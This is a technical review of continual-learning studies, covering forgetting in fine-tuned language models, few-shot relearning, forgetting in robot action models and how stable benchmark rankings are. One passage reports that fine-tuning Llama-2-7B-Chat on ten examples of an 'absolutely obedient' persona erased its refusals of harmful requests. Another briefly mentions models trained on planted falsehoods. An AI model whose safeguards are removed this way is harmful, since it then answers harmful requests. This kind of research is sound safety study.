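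Larger models generally forgot less. For s1.1, forgetting fell by half from 7 to 32 billion parameters. For the coding models, it showed no steady trend (6.8, 7.6, 8.0 and 6.4 percent from smallest to largest), but the larger ones started with more correct answers. As a share of each model's initial correct answers, forgetting fell steadily, from 13 percent at 3 billion parameters to 9 percent at 32 billion.

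Harmon and colleagues also tried to restore lost answers by averaging a model's weights with those of its earlier version. This had worked in other studies. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports up to three times fewer right-to-wrong changes, and weight averaging gave the best balance in FoMo-in-Flux. In Harmon and colleagues' tests, averaging helped only slightly with the first OpenThinker model and failed with OpenThinker3 and Qwen2.5-Coder. The merged OpenThinker3 often repeated words without ever answering. A likely reason for the failures is that training had moved these models' weights much further, by about 20 percent of their original size for OpenThinker3 and 87 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 1.8 percent for the first OpenThinker model. The coding result also needs checking, because the table is meant to compare the merged model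 with the Qwen2.5 base model, but its ceilings match Qwen2.5-Coder in seven of the eight categories that allow a comparison.

### Losses from random sampling

Language models usually choose each word at random from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. Harmon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, so the same model can answer a question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces data noise, but prediction noise still turns some right answers into wrong ones.

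Random losses inflate a count of lost answers, whereas in an average, random gains tend to cancel them. Harmon and colleagues ran each test at least three times and report small variations between runs (±0.2 points for the 7.7 percent forgotten by s1.1 7B). But every run includes random losses, so averaging the runs makes the figure more stable without removing the inflation.

Intellect-2 gives a rough idea of the size of this excess. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training hardly changed the model, yet it shows 1.3 percent forgetting and 1.4 percent gain. If it had made a new guess on every four-option question it didn't know, both rates would be about 3 percent even without training. For the weaker starting model of s1.1 7B, new guesses would produce about 4.4 percent forgetting, more than half of the amount measured. The real share due to guessing is probably smaller, because models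 repeat some guesses. An evaluator could measure this share by comparing two existing runs of the same starting model.

As a check, Harmon and colleagues counted only the questions on which two runs agreed, both before and after training. The results correlated strongly with the corrected rates, which supports the comparisons between models and stages. But the correlation doesn't show that the rates themselves are accurate, since one measure could be consistently higher than the other.

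Even without random sampling, the new data may not be the cause of a lost answer. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that text classifiers got some previously correct answers wrong after even the slightest changes to the training process.

If several trained models lose the same answers, chance seems a less likely cause. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes two pairs of models that continued pretraining from the same starting point. In each pair, one model was trained on truthful texts and the other on texts with planted falsehoods. Both models in one pair lost the same 1,423 MMLU answers, both in the other pair lost the same 750, and all four lost the same 440. If the two pairs' losses were unrelated, the overlap would be about 100.

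Luck could still explain much of the overlap, because all four trained models are compared with the same set of starting answers. The starting model was right on 77.4 percent of roughly 14,000 questions, which implies that about 1,060 of its correct answers were lucky guesses. If all four trained models guessed again on those questions, they would all miss about 335 of them. The drop in average accuracy, to between 69.3 and 73.3 percent, is better evidence of real loss.

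### Prompts and answer formats

When training starts from a base model, the test conditions before and after usually differ. Base models were given several solved examples in the prompt, because without them they often answer in an unusable form. The instruction-tuned and reasoning models were given instructions and no solved examples. On MMLU, the base models also answered without any working, while the later models reasoned step by step. Seven of the nine tests in the multiple-choice mathematics category are MMLU subjects, so some of the gain there may come from letting the later models show their working. The lack of solved examples could also explain part of the loss in "Culture", if the examples had helped the base models understand its two tasks.

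Comparisons between two base models, or between an instruction-tuned model and a later version of it, are easier to interpret because the prompts stay the same. Training an instruction-tuned model further on a small amount of data still causes modest forgetting, so changes in prompts can't account for all the forgetting.

When Harmon and colleagues tested the coding models with chat prompts and no solved examples, forgetting appeared to be large. Adding solved examples to the prompt removed much of this apparent forgetting. Without them, a coding model asked who was president of the US might answer and then append code, often containing more answers, which made it hard for the scoring program to find the intended one. The Nemotron models similarly gave a number instead of the letter next to it, or put the answer inside a Python program.

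To reduce such errors, Harmon and colleagues used another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to extract the answers from the responses. This shrank the unusually large losses of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct but left the overall trends unchanged. But the extracting model also received the correct answer, so it may have counted some ambiguous responses as correct.

*CapTrack* (2026) separates these problems by testing what a model can do, how it behaves by default and whether it follows a required format. A coding model that knows who the president is but appends a program to its answer would do well on the first kind of test and badly on the others. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't make this distinction, and that a "forgotten" answer may only be harder to elicit, which retesting after giving the model a few examples could show.

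### Do released models forget less than academic ones?

Harmon and colleagues list ten earlier studies of language models and rate the forgetting in seven of them as high. They conclude that widely used training pipelines cause far less forgetting than academic task sequences. Part of this contrast arises because the earlier studies and the paper's own results are rated on different scales. One study in the "high" group reports a drop of about 10 percent on MMLU, but 10 percent forgetting in the paper's own results would be on the border between low and moderate. The MMLU drop is also a net figure, in which any gains have already offset some of the losses. Still, most of the general-purpose models in the table gained more answers than they lost, whereas the arithmetic accuracy of the chat models in TRACE collapsed.

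The mixture of training data may well be the cause. Academic sequences usually present one narrow task at a time, while developers can mix many subjects in every stage, which works like replay. Released models with narrow training look much more like the academic ones. Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B and OpenThinker3 7B both started from Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B, but Nemotron forgot 17.7 percent, while OpenThinker3, which had a broader mixture, forgot 8.4 percent. Their training also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the mixture.

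In a more controlled test, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz trained Qwen3-4B on C-STANCE, the Chinese opinion task from TRACE, and measured accuracy on four tasks that they never replayed. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 4.34 points with no replay and by 3.99 points with replay of one older task, but rose by 0.86 points with replay of four older tasks. Accuracy on C-STANCE rose by nearly 28 points in all three cases. Replaying a wider range of tasks therefore protected abilities that the replayed data didn't directly cover.

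The learning rate can matter even more. In another of their experiments, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B trained on 1,024 examples of the same task:

| Learning rate | Change on the new task | Correct answers retained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | +12.0 | 97.0% |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 | 89.6% |
| 0.000003 | +9.7 | 82.2% |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 | 32.9% |

An academic study with a poorly chosen learning rate could therefore find severe forgetting that a developer would avoid by tuning the rate, with no loss of performance on the new task.

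The amount of data explains less. Models trained on little reasoning data all forgot less than 8 percent, but those trained on a lot of it showed no clear pattern. At one point, Harmon and colleagues call the relationship between data volume and forgetting "monotonic", which doesn't fit their results for large datasets.

They also find no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates written answers, and reinforcement learning, where it gets rewards for its own answers. But their groups mix different starting models and data, which could hide an effect. *Retaining by Doing* compares the two methods directly on Llama and Qwen models and finds that reinforcement learning consistently causes less forgetting, with equal or better results on the new task.

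Selection may also contribute. Developers test their models before release, often on well-known benchmarks such as MMLU, and can discard a run that does badly, but academic papers deliberately include failed baselines. A sample of released models is therefore weak evidence of how often this kind of training goes wrong.

Finally, most of the pairings cover a single training stage, and losses can build up over several. The known share of liberal arts questions fell from 74.2 percent for the Qwen2.5 7B base model to 49.5 percent after pretraining on mathematics, and then to 24.5 percent after the training that produced Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. Some of the second drop must come from how Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct answers, since it sometimes produced random text in several languages. A different reasoning model built from the same mathematics model reached 56.2 percent.

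Colasurdo and colleagues found a sharper contrast between training in one stage and training in several. They used LoRA to train Janus-Pro-7B on Welsh text, and none of its other abilities got measurably worse. They then trained the resulting model on anime-style images. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.6 to 4,634 on Welsh and reached about 17 times the original model's level on general English. MMLU accuracy was only slightly lower than the original model's, at 47.2 percent compared with 48.1.

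## Retesting after a few examples: knowledge lost or only hard to reach

Harmon and colleagues pointed out that an answer that looks forgotten may only be harder to elicit, and that retesting the model after a few examples could show whether it is. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, applied such a retest to image classifiers. They saved the model after each task. For every saved model and every task, past or future, they drew k examples from the task's training data, trained the model on them for ten gradient steps, and measured its accuracy on the task's full test set.

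The tests use k = 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 examples. With k = 0 the result is the ordinary accuracy table, and the other values give four more tables for the same models. A sequence of 20 tasks needs 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 tests. Each test starts again from the saved model, so the examples for one task can't affect the score on another.

### Five image sequences and six training methods

| Sequence | Tasks | Classes per task | What changes between tasks |
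|---|---|---|---|
| SEQ-MNIST-5 | 5 | 2 | The pair of handwritten digits |
| SEQ-CIFAR100-10 | 10 | 10 | A random group of everyday objects |
| SEQ-CIFAR100-20 | 20 | 5 | A random group of everyday objects |
| STRUCT-CIFAR100-20 | 20 | 5 | A group of related classes, such as five kinds of flower |
| ROT-MNIST-20 | 20 | 10 | The rotation of all ten digits, by a further 20 degrees each time |

The random groups overlap in content, since one task may include roses and a later one tulips. Grouping related classes removes most of that overlap. In the rotation sequence, the digits have rotated 360 degrees by the nineteenth task, so the last two tasks nearly repeat the first two.

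The network trained on the digit pairs is tiny, with one hidden layer of 16 units (32 in the paper's appendix). The other sequences use ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights. Both networks start from random weights.

Plain training is the baseline. The replay method, ER, stores 500 old examples. DER++ also stores the model's old outputs for its examples and trains the model to keep matching those outputs. EWC protects important weights, as in MedCL-Bench. AGEM is a version of GEM that needs less computation. MER combines replay with updates meant to make learning one example help with others.

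### Relearning or learning afresh

When tested without examples, models trained the plain way often score close to chance on earlier tasks, while models trained with replay methods nearly keep their original accuracy. Giving the models five examples brings plain training close to the replay methods on those tasks. An evaluator who used only the ordinary accuracy table would have missed this recovery and called the loss catastrophic.

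Five examples might be enough to learn an easy task from nothing, so the recovery needs a control. The control is the set of tasks that a saved model hasn't been trained on yet, with the same number of examples and the same ten steps. Inamdar and colleagues found that accuracy rose much less on these tasks than on the old ones, so the model must have kept something from its earlier training that made relearning faster.

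It's less clear what the model kept. The appendix classes the sequence of related groups as domain-incremental, which would mean all 20 tasks share the same five outputs, so one output might stand for a beaver in one task and an orchid in another. A network could keep every visual feature it needs and still score at chance until a few examples reassign its outputs. Chat models in TRACE similarly scored zero for correct answers in the wrong format.

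Comparisons between methods also need care, because the learning rate for the ten steps often differs. On the rotated digits, it is 0.1 for ER and 0.003 for DER++. With so few steps, a rate 33 times higher lets a model change much more. SEQ-CIFAR100-10 and STRUCT-CIFAR100-20 use the same rate for all methods, so they give the fairest comparison.

The retest may not save any storage. In the paper's description of the procedure, k is the number of examples from the task, but the discussion refers to examples per class. If k is the number per class, using five examples for each of CIFAR100's 100 classes would require 500 images, the same number as in ER's buffer. The retest would instead save training time, because the model would be trained on an old task again only when someone needed that task.

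### Plasticity on tasks the model hasn't seen

Accuracy just after training, the usual measure of plasticity, is nearly the same for all six methods because each task comes with enough training for almost any of them to do well. Accuracy on future tasks after ten examples separates the methods much more clearly.

EWC does well on the short sequence of digit pairs but falls behind on the longer ones, and its accuracy on future tasks declines after the first few tasks. This is probably because EWC protects more and more weights as the sequence grows. A low learning rate in the retest can't be the cause, because EWC used the same rate as plain training on SEQ-CIFAR100-20 and twice the rate of plain training on the rotated digits. EWC can still learn a new task with full training, but it becomes slower to learn.

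AGEM adapts well when tasks have little in common but poorly on SEQ-CIFAR100-10, where the tasks overlap. Plain training stays competitive throughout, which makes sense because it doesn't restrict changes to the weights.

### Measuring the speed of adaptation

An older measure, the learning-curve area, comes from the 2019 paper that introduced AGEM. If Z(k) is average accuracy after k examples, then

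Learning-curve area = [ Z(0) + Z(1) + … + Z(K) ] / (K + 1)

Despite its name, this is an average accuracy. A model can score well because it starts high, because it improves quickly, or because it ends high. Inamdar and colleagues wanted to isolate the speed of improvement, and their measure, per-shot plasticity, works in three steps:

1. Take the model's error after each number of examples, and rescale the errors so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0.
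2. Join the rescaled errors into a curve and find the area under it. Between two neighbouring tests, the area is the number of extra examples times the average of the two errors.
3. Divide by the largest number of examples.

A lower result means faster adaptation. The table shows both measures for three invented models, with accuracy in percent. The learning-curve area here is the average of the five tests.

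| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Learning-curve area | Per-shot plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 70 | 78 | 80 | 61.6 | 0.13 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 46.0 | 0.40 |
| C | 80 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 82.6 | 0.40 |

Model A's error falls from 80 percent to 20 percent, giving rescaled errors of 1, 0.33, 0.17, 0.03 and 0. The four pieces of area are 0.67, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.08. They add up to 1.30, which divided by ten gives 0.13. Models A and B start and finish at the same accuracy, but A makes most of its progress with the first example, and the measure clearly reflects this.

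Model C is more accurate than A after any number of examples, yet its per-shot plasticity is three times worse. Rescaling discards how much a model improves, so C's gain of 6 points counts the same as B's gain of 60. It also magnifies noise when the total gain is small. (The printed formula subtracts the lowest error only once, after adding up the area, instead of at every point. It would give 2.5 for model C, although the paper describes a measure between 0 and 1.)

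Replay methods have high accuracy after a few examples but poor per-shot plasticity, and Inamdar and colleagues suggest that these methods may be the wrong choice when examples are scarce. That would be good advice only if another method were more accurate with the number of examples available. Accuracy should therefore be reported alongside per-shot plasticity.

Of the six methods, only AGEM adapted much faster as the sequence went on, and only on the groups of related classes. Inamdar and colleagues got a steadier improvement on most sequences by adjusting the weights before each task with a few examples from up to three upcoming tasks, though most users wouldn't have those examples yet.

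### Robot models on LIBERO

ResNet-18 had learned nothing before its first task, so these results may not apply to large pretrained models. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* examines a similar question in models that take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. The study uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sequences of ten tasks. In Spatial, the robot picks up the same bowl from different places. In Object, it puts different groceries in a basket. In Goal, it performs different actions in one scene, and in LIBERO-10, it performs longer tasks in varied scenes.

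Pi0 and GR00T N1.5 are pretrained models with about 3 billion parameters each. BC-Transformer has about 15 million and learns nearly everything from scratch. The table shows forgetting on Object, measured as the average drop in success rate (in percentage points) over all later checkpoints.

| Stored frames per task | Pi0 | GR00T N1.5 | BC-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6 | 75.2 | – |
| 10 | 51.1 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
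| 100 | 4.3 | 11.7 | 40.2 |
| 1,000 | −1.1 | 1.9 | 13.2 |

The resistance to forgetting in the title therefore depends on replay. The pretrained models lose most of what they learned without stored frames, but keep nearly all of it with 100 frames, about 2 percent of a task's data. The small model still forgets heavily with 100 frames.

Pretraining isn't the only cause of low forgetting. A version of Pi0 that started from random weights also showed no net forgetting with 1,000 stored frames, but its success rate just after learning averaged 65.5 percent across three sequences, compared with 86.3 percent for the pretrained version. It may have appeared to forget little partly because it had learned less. Among versions without pretraining, larger models also forgot less.

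Physical robots show a similar pattern. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained the newer model π0.5 on five one-arm tasks and, separately, on five two-arm tasks. The tasks included hanging up a cup and folding a T-shirt, and were scored from 0 to 100 with partial credit. Without replay, backward transfer was −81.0 on the one-arm tasks and −68.6 on the two-arm tasks. With replay, it was +1.5 and +1.9.

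Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated benchmarks overstate resistance to forgetting because the tasks are too alike and pretraining data often include the benchmarks. They also object that earlier studies set the scale of the robot's movements using data from the whole sequence, including tasks the robot hasn't reached. All three criticisms are reasonable, but the contrast with simulation is smaller than the paper suggests, since Pi0 and GR00T N1.5 also forgot severely on LIBERO without replay.

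### Swapping old and new components

To find where the loss occurs, the LIBERO study splits Pi0 into a backbone, which processes images and language, and an action head, which produces movements. The experiment stores only ten frames per task, so forgetting is high. For example, after the model learns task 4 and then task 5, the study builds two hybrids. One combines the backbone from after task 5 with the action head from after task 4, and the other does the reverse. The study then tests both on task 4.

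Both hybrids did worse than the model after task 4 and better than the model after task 5. The newer backbone did more damage than the newer action head in all four sequences. The backbone did the most damage on LIBERO-10, where the scenes vary most. The newer action head did little damage on Object, where the movements are similar throughout.

The study concludes that the backbone is the main source of forgetting. That may be right, but swapping parts tests both whether each has kept its knowledge and whether they still work together. The backbone could retain everything about task 4 but encode it in a way the older action head can't use. Training also updated all the weights of Pi0's vision encoder but only small LoRA matrices in the action head, so the backbone could change more.

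### How fast lost skills return

The next experiment retrains the model on the forgotten task, starting with the backbone as it was after training on the following task. The table gives the number of steps needed to regain the earlier peak success rate, as a percentage of the original training steps.

| Sequence | Pi0 | BC-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 6.6 | 136 |
| Object | 6.7 | 180 |
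| Goal | 6.2 | 33 |
| LIBERO-10 | 10.5 | 187 |

Pi0 recovers with about a tenth of the original training or less. BC-Transformer needs more training than it did the first time on three of the four sequences, but its result on Goal shows that a small model can also retain useful knowledge.

Retraining here uses the task's entire dataset, unlike the image classifier test, which uses only a few examples. If the percentages refer to the usual 10,000 steps of eight frames each, Pi0 trains on between 5,000 and 8,400 frames before it recovers. A full dataset has roughly 5,000 to 6,700 frames, so recovery takes about one pass through all the old data.

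The Pi0 test also comes only one task after the skill was learned, and *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to test later as well. Its networks learned an artificial grammar and then trained on a version with some rules deleted. The longer this second stage lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn the deleted rules. At first, they relearned most of those rules much faster than a new network could learn them, but this advantage eventually disappeared. Testing Pi0 again after nine later tasks would show whether its advantage fades too.

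### Stricter controls for relearning

The best control uses refresher examples that cannot teach the test answers. In their 2025 study of spurious forgetting, Zheng and colleagues trained a language model on facts about 100,000 invented people and then on questions about them. When training moved on to new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps. They then retrained the model on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent when they did this at that point in training, and to 96 percent when they did it at the end. Since the refresher questions contained none of the tested facts, the model must have kept those facts.

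Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, asked how much easier it is to relearn one particular fact. Zhou taught the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B invented statements such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". In a matched version, the model saw the name and the answer just as often but never together. Zhou then trained both versions on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, which made the model partly forget the old ones.

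Facts the model had once learned took about 0.7 fewer updates to relearn than the roughly four needed to teach a completely new fact, a saving of 18 percent. A third version, which had learned a wrong answer to the same question, showed no such saving, so practice with the question alone doesn't seem to explain the result. The saving is far smaller than Pi0's. The two experiments are too different to compare directly, but some of Pi0's fast recovery may come from general familiarity with the scenes and movements. Retraining Pi0 on a similar task it had never learned would show how much.

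*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) combines relearning with component swapping in speech recognisers that were trained on one language and then switched abruptly to another. In one experiment, the model's recognition of German fell almost to its level on shuffled audio. The models still relearned their first language 14 percent faster than models that had never heard it. Replacing their earliest layers with those of a model without that early experience removed much of the advantage, or all of it according to the paper's abstract. Unlike the Pi0 swaps, this test links faster relearning to a particular part of the network.

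### When nobody supplies the examples

A deployed model usually gets no refresher before a user gives it a task. A robot that drops the cup has still failed at the task, even if 700 training steps would restore the skill. Accuracy without examples is therefore still the most important measure for deciding whether to release a model.

Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that made it adopt an absolutely obedient persona, and its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100 percent to zero. Training on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99 percent. The model had evidently kept most of what it needed to refuse, but before the second round of training it would have answered harmful requests.

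Recovery speed is more useful for planning maintenance, because an operator can refresh a skill that comes back quickly instead of training it again from the start. But refreshing requires old examples, which the operator could often have used for replay. On LIBERO, storing 1,000 frames per task for replay prevented almost all of Pi0's forgetting, so little would have needed repair. Refreshing makes more sense when users need only a few of many old tasks, or when nobody notices a loss until after training.

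Language models sometimes need no retraining if the prompt includes solved examples, as with Harmon and colleagues' coding models. Inamdar and colleagues leave this kind of retest to future work.

Restoring old facts may not even require old examples. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model OLMo 2 1B on new facts and saw its recall of old ones collapse. They then removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts but lowered recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. They explain the collapse as a shift that moves all the old facts together and hides them, alongside a slower erosion of individual facts that removing the direction can't undo.

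Accuracy without examples can still overstate what a model has retained if the test conditions never change. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, repeated the Pi0 experiment with 1,000 stored frames per task. They also tested the old tasks under seven kinds of change, including different lighting, camera angles, object layouts and wording. The table shows the average drop in success rate after learning, in percentage points.

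| Sequence | Original conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.6 | 40 |
| Object | −0.5 | 48 |
| Goal | −1.7 | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −3.6 | 16 |

Under changed conditions, success on an old task often fell to nearly zero after one or two more tasks. The drop was smaller on LIBERO-10 because success there was lower to begin with. Most later scores on it were zero, so the smaller drop doesn't mean better retention.

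Here too, some of the information survived. Ruiz and colleagues trained simple linear models to read the object's position from Pi0's internal activity. A linear model trained on the original scenes failed on the changed ones, but one trained on the changed scenes usually recovered much of the information. They suggest that replaying only the original scenes narrows what the robot can handle. Their results come from one model and one random seed, and they didn't test replay with more varied scenes, the most direct check of that explanation.

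## The same methods under new tuning and new task sequences: how stable rankings are

Every continual learning method has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty on changing weights. Researchers usually try many settings on a task sequence, keep the best ones and report results on the same sequence. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, object that nobody could do this in practice, because the later tasks don't exist when training begins. They add that many papers, including those that introduced several of the methods below, tuned directly on the test data.

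### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Cha and Cho's alternative has two phases:

1. In the tuning phase, they split one dataset into tasks and draw 30 random combinations of settings. They train the model with each combination on five class orders and keep the combination with the best results.
2. In the evaluation phase, they take a dataset with different classes and split it into the same number of tasks. They train with the chosen settings on five class orders, without further tuning, and report those results.

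Each method therefore needs 150 training runs for every tuning sequence, and the whole study took more than 8,000. All the experiments are class-incremental.

The first set uses networks without pretraining. In the table, methods were tuned on 100 ImageNet classes and evaluated on 100 others, with each group split into ten tasks. "Final" is accuracy on all the classes at the end. "Average" is accuracy on the classes seen so far, averaged over the ten checkpoints.

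| Method | Tuning, final | Tuning, average | Evaluation, final | Evaluation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 44.8 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 61.5 |
| iCaRL | 42.6 | 61.3 | 42.4 | 63.4 |
| BiC | 54.2 | 67.3 | 58.8 | 71.8 |
| WA | 54.7 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 72.9 |
| PODNet | 55.4 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 71.8 |
| DER | 63.3 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| FOSTER | 58.4 | 72.0 | 61.5 | 68.4 |
| MEMO | 57.9 | 71.3 | 61.9 | 71.4 |

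DER (dynamically expandable representation, unrelated to the DER++ of the previous section) adds a new feature network for every task. FOSTER and MEMO are newer methods that also expand the network, and their papers reported small gains over DER. Cha and Cho conclude that the newer methods do much worse on unseen data than older ones such as WA, BiC and PODNet. This is true of average accuracy, except that MEMO trails BiC and PODNet by less than half a point, but FOSTER and MEMO beat all three on final accuracy.

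The newer methods' failure to beat DER is clearer, but changing the dataset doesn't explain it, because DER was already about five points ahead on final accuracy in the tuning phase. DER also had the highest final accuracy in nine of the study's ten evaluations without pretraining. Its drawback is that its number of parameters grows with every task. BEEF, another recent method, nearly matched DER in one evaluation (75.1 against 75.8), but in many others its training broke down for some random seeds.

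The search may also have favoured simple methods. Replay has seven settings and FOSTER has 13, and the six extra settings multiply the number of combinations by 10,000. Thirty random draws are therefore much less likely to include a good combination for FOSTER than for Replay. This is fair for comparing how methods perform after limited tuning, but not for finding which is best when well tuned.

With pretrained models, the choice of tuning data had a much larger effect on one method. Cha and Cho tested six methods on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt train small prompts beside the frozen model, while Adam-Adapter, RanPAC and EASE classify images by comparing their features with a typical feature for each class. The next table gives final accuracy on the same 100 classes of ImageNet-R, split into ten tasks, with settings tuned on each of two datasets.

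| Method | Tuned on birds (CUB) | Tuned on other ImageNet-R classes |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| DualPrompt | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| CODA-Prompt | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| Adam-Adapter | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| RanPAC | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| EASE | 63.4 | 78.3 |

EASE goes from last to second when only the tuning data change, while no other method moves by more than two points. This is possibly because the pretrained features already suit birds, so tuning on birds favours settings that adapt the model very little. In the 20-task version, the settings tuned on birds had a third of the learning rate and half the adapter width of those tuned on ImageNet-R.

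RanPAC was usually the best method, but it sometimes failed badly. With settings from ImageNet-R, its final accuracy on 20 tasks of ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers) averaged 38.5%, with a standard deviation of 31.1 percentage points. Three runs near 64% and two near zero would produce nearly the same figures. Its accuracy averaged over the sequence was still 67.7%, so the failures probably came near the end. Reporting only means would hide this unreliability and make RanPAC look mediocre here.

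In the paper, RanPAC scores 78.3 on ten tasks of CUB-200 with the published settings and 90.0 with settings tuned on ImageNet-R, although the test should be the same. The lower score needs checking because the table for the published settings may have the wrong dataset label. That table is therefore weak evidence of how the methods compare under the usual protocol.

### Rank correlation and trainable depth

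Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), measures how far two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of methods and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose five methods rank A, B, C, D, E on one test and B, A, C, E, D on another. Of the ten pairs, eight keep their order and two (A and B, D and E) swap, so Kendall's τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

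For the eight methods in the first table, τ between the tuning and evaluation rankings is 0.79 on final accuracy but 0.43 on average accuracy. The stability of a ranking therefore depends on the metric as well as the data.

Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, used τ to test the effect of how many layers of the network may change, a choice that papers often treat as a detail. They trained the last one, two, three or six of ResNet-18's eight blocks of layers, or all eight, and froze the rest for the whole sequence. They compared online EWC, LwF, GEM, DER and SI, which protects weights that mattered for earlier tasks. (The paper identifies DER as the expanding method but describes replayed outputs, which fits the older relative of DER++.) The data were CIFAR-100 and four sets of small grey images: handwritten digits in two versions, Japanese characters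 and clothing. They ran every combination in the same 11 task orders.

Mean agreement (τ) between depths ranged from 0.49 on clothing to 0.79 on Japanese characters. With five methods, a τ of 0.49 means that two or three of the ten pairs swap order, and 0.79 means that about one does. Disagreement was consistently strongest between the shallowest and deepest training. Training more blocks also led to larger updates and more forgetting.

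Some of these swaps may be due to chance. The grey-image tasks have only two classes each, and where methods score almost the same, a different random seed could reorder them. Repeating the runs at each depth with new seeds would give a baseline for τ. Iordache and colleagues also used the same hyperparameters at every depth, so a method might rank lower at one depth only because its settings didn't suit that depth.

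The larger problem for pretrained models is that this ResNet-18 started from random weights, so freezing its early layers preserved random features rather than the useful ones a pretrained model has. The study also covers only the task-incremental setting. Some evidence suggests that depth matters after pretraining too. *PACE* (2026), a study of pretrained audio models, found that adapting the model to the first task worked better with the early layers frozen. Training all the layers often gave worse results than not adapting the model.

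### A search for difficult task sequences

A ranking can also be unstable because the test is too easy. On CIFAR-100, several recent methods score between 91 and 93 percent, so tiny differences decide their order. In *CLDyB*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025) respond with a benchmark that chooses each task during the evaluation. They also want to reduce the advantage a model gets when test tasks resemble its pretraining data.

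Their main pool has 2,043 classes from 22 datasets, including food, animals, buildings and satellite images. A sequence has ten tasks of 20 classes. There are more than 10^47 ways to choose a single task, so the search narrows them down:

1. It builds candidate tasks from similar-looking classes. The first class is random, and each later one is the class whose features, according to the current models, are closest to those already in the task.
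2. It groups the candidates by which models find them hard, and samples evenly from the groups. Otherwise, most candidates might exploit the same weakness.
3. It trains the models on a candidate and then on one further task, to estimate how much difficulty the choice would cause. A method called Monte Carlo tree search repeats this for different candidates within a fixed computing budget.
4. It selects the candidate with the highest score, trains every model on it and returns to the first step with the updated models.

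The score is average forgetting minus new-task accuracy. In the invented table from the first section, that is 11 − 88.3 = −77.3. This is almost the negative of final average accuracy (81), so the search mostly selects tasks that lower final accuracy. It can select a task that is hard to learn even if the task causes no forgetting. Final accuracy was 26 percent lower than on random sequences, but retention was only 9 percent lower, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in learning the tasks.

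The search included five methods, and four others were trained on the finished sequences. The table shows final accuracy for seven of the nine. The last column shows results from a separate test on random tasks from datasets outside the other benchmarks.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Search, easy | Search, hard | Separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (ER) | 67.9 | 55.1 | 76.3 | 54.8 | 79.9 |
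| DualPrompt | 86.5 | 68.1 | 69.0 | 41.9 | 70.8 |
| LAE | 85.6 | 72.7 | 70.1 | 48.1 | 71.1 |
| PGP | 86.9 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 44.0 | 68.7 |
| SLCA | 91.5 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 56.2 | 80.3 |
| RanPAC | 92.2 | 78.1 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 81.0 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 92.6 | 75.1 | 80.1 | 62.5 | 84.9 |
| τ with separate test | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.90 | – |

Simple replay ranks last on the two standard benchmarks but fourth on the hard sequences, above DualPrompt, LAE and PGP, which train only small added parts. Rankings on the hard sequences also predict the ranking on the separate test much better than rankings on the standard benchmarks do, which Chen and colleagues present as evidence that the hard sequences are more reliable.

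However, the difficulty of the tasks may explain little of that. The easy sequences, which come from a version of the search that puts less weight on difficulty, have a τ of 0.81. With seven methods, 0.81 and 0.90 differ only in the ordering of one pair. Chen and colleagues also copied the standard scores from other papers but ran the search sequences and the separate test themselves. Using the same code and settings for both would make those rankings agree more. Half of the disagreements with the standard benchmarks involve replay, whose published scores could reflect a smaller memory or weaker tuning. Running all seven methods on CIFAR-100 under the same conditions would settle this.

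### Do hard sequences represent real use?

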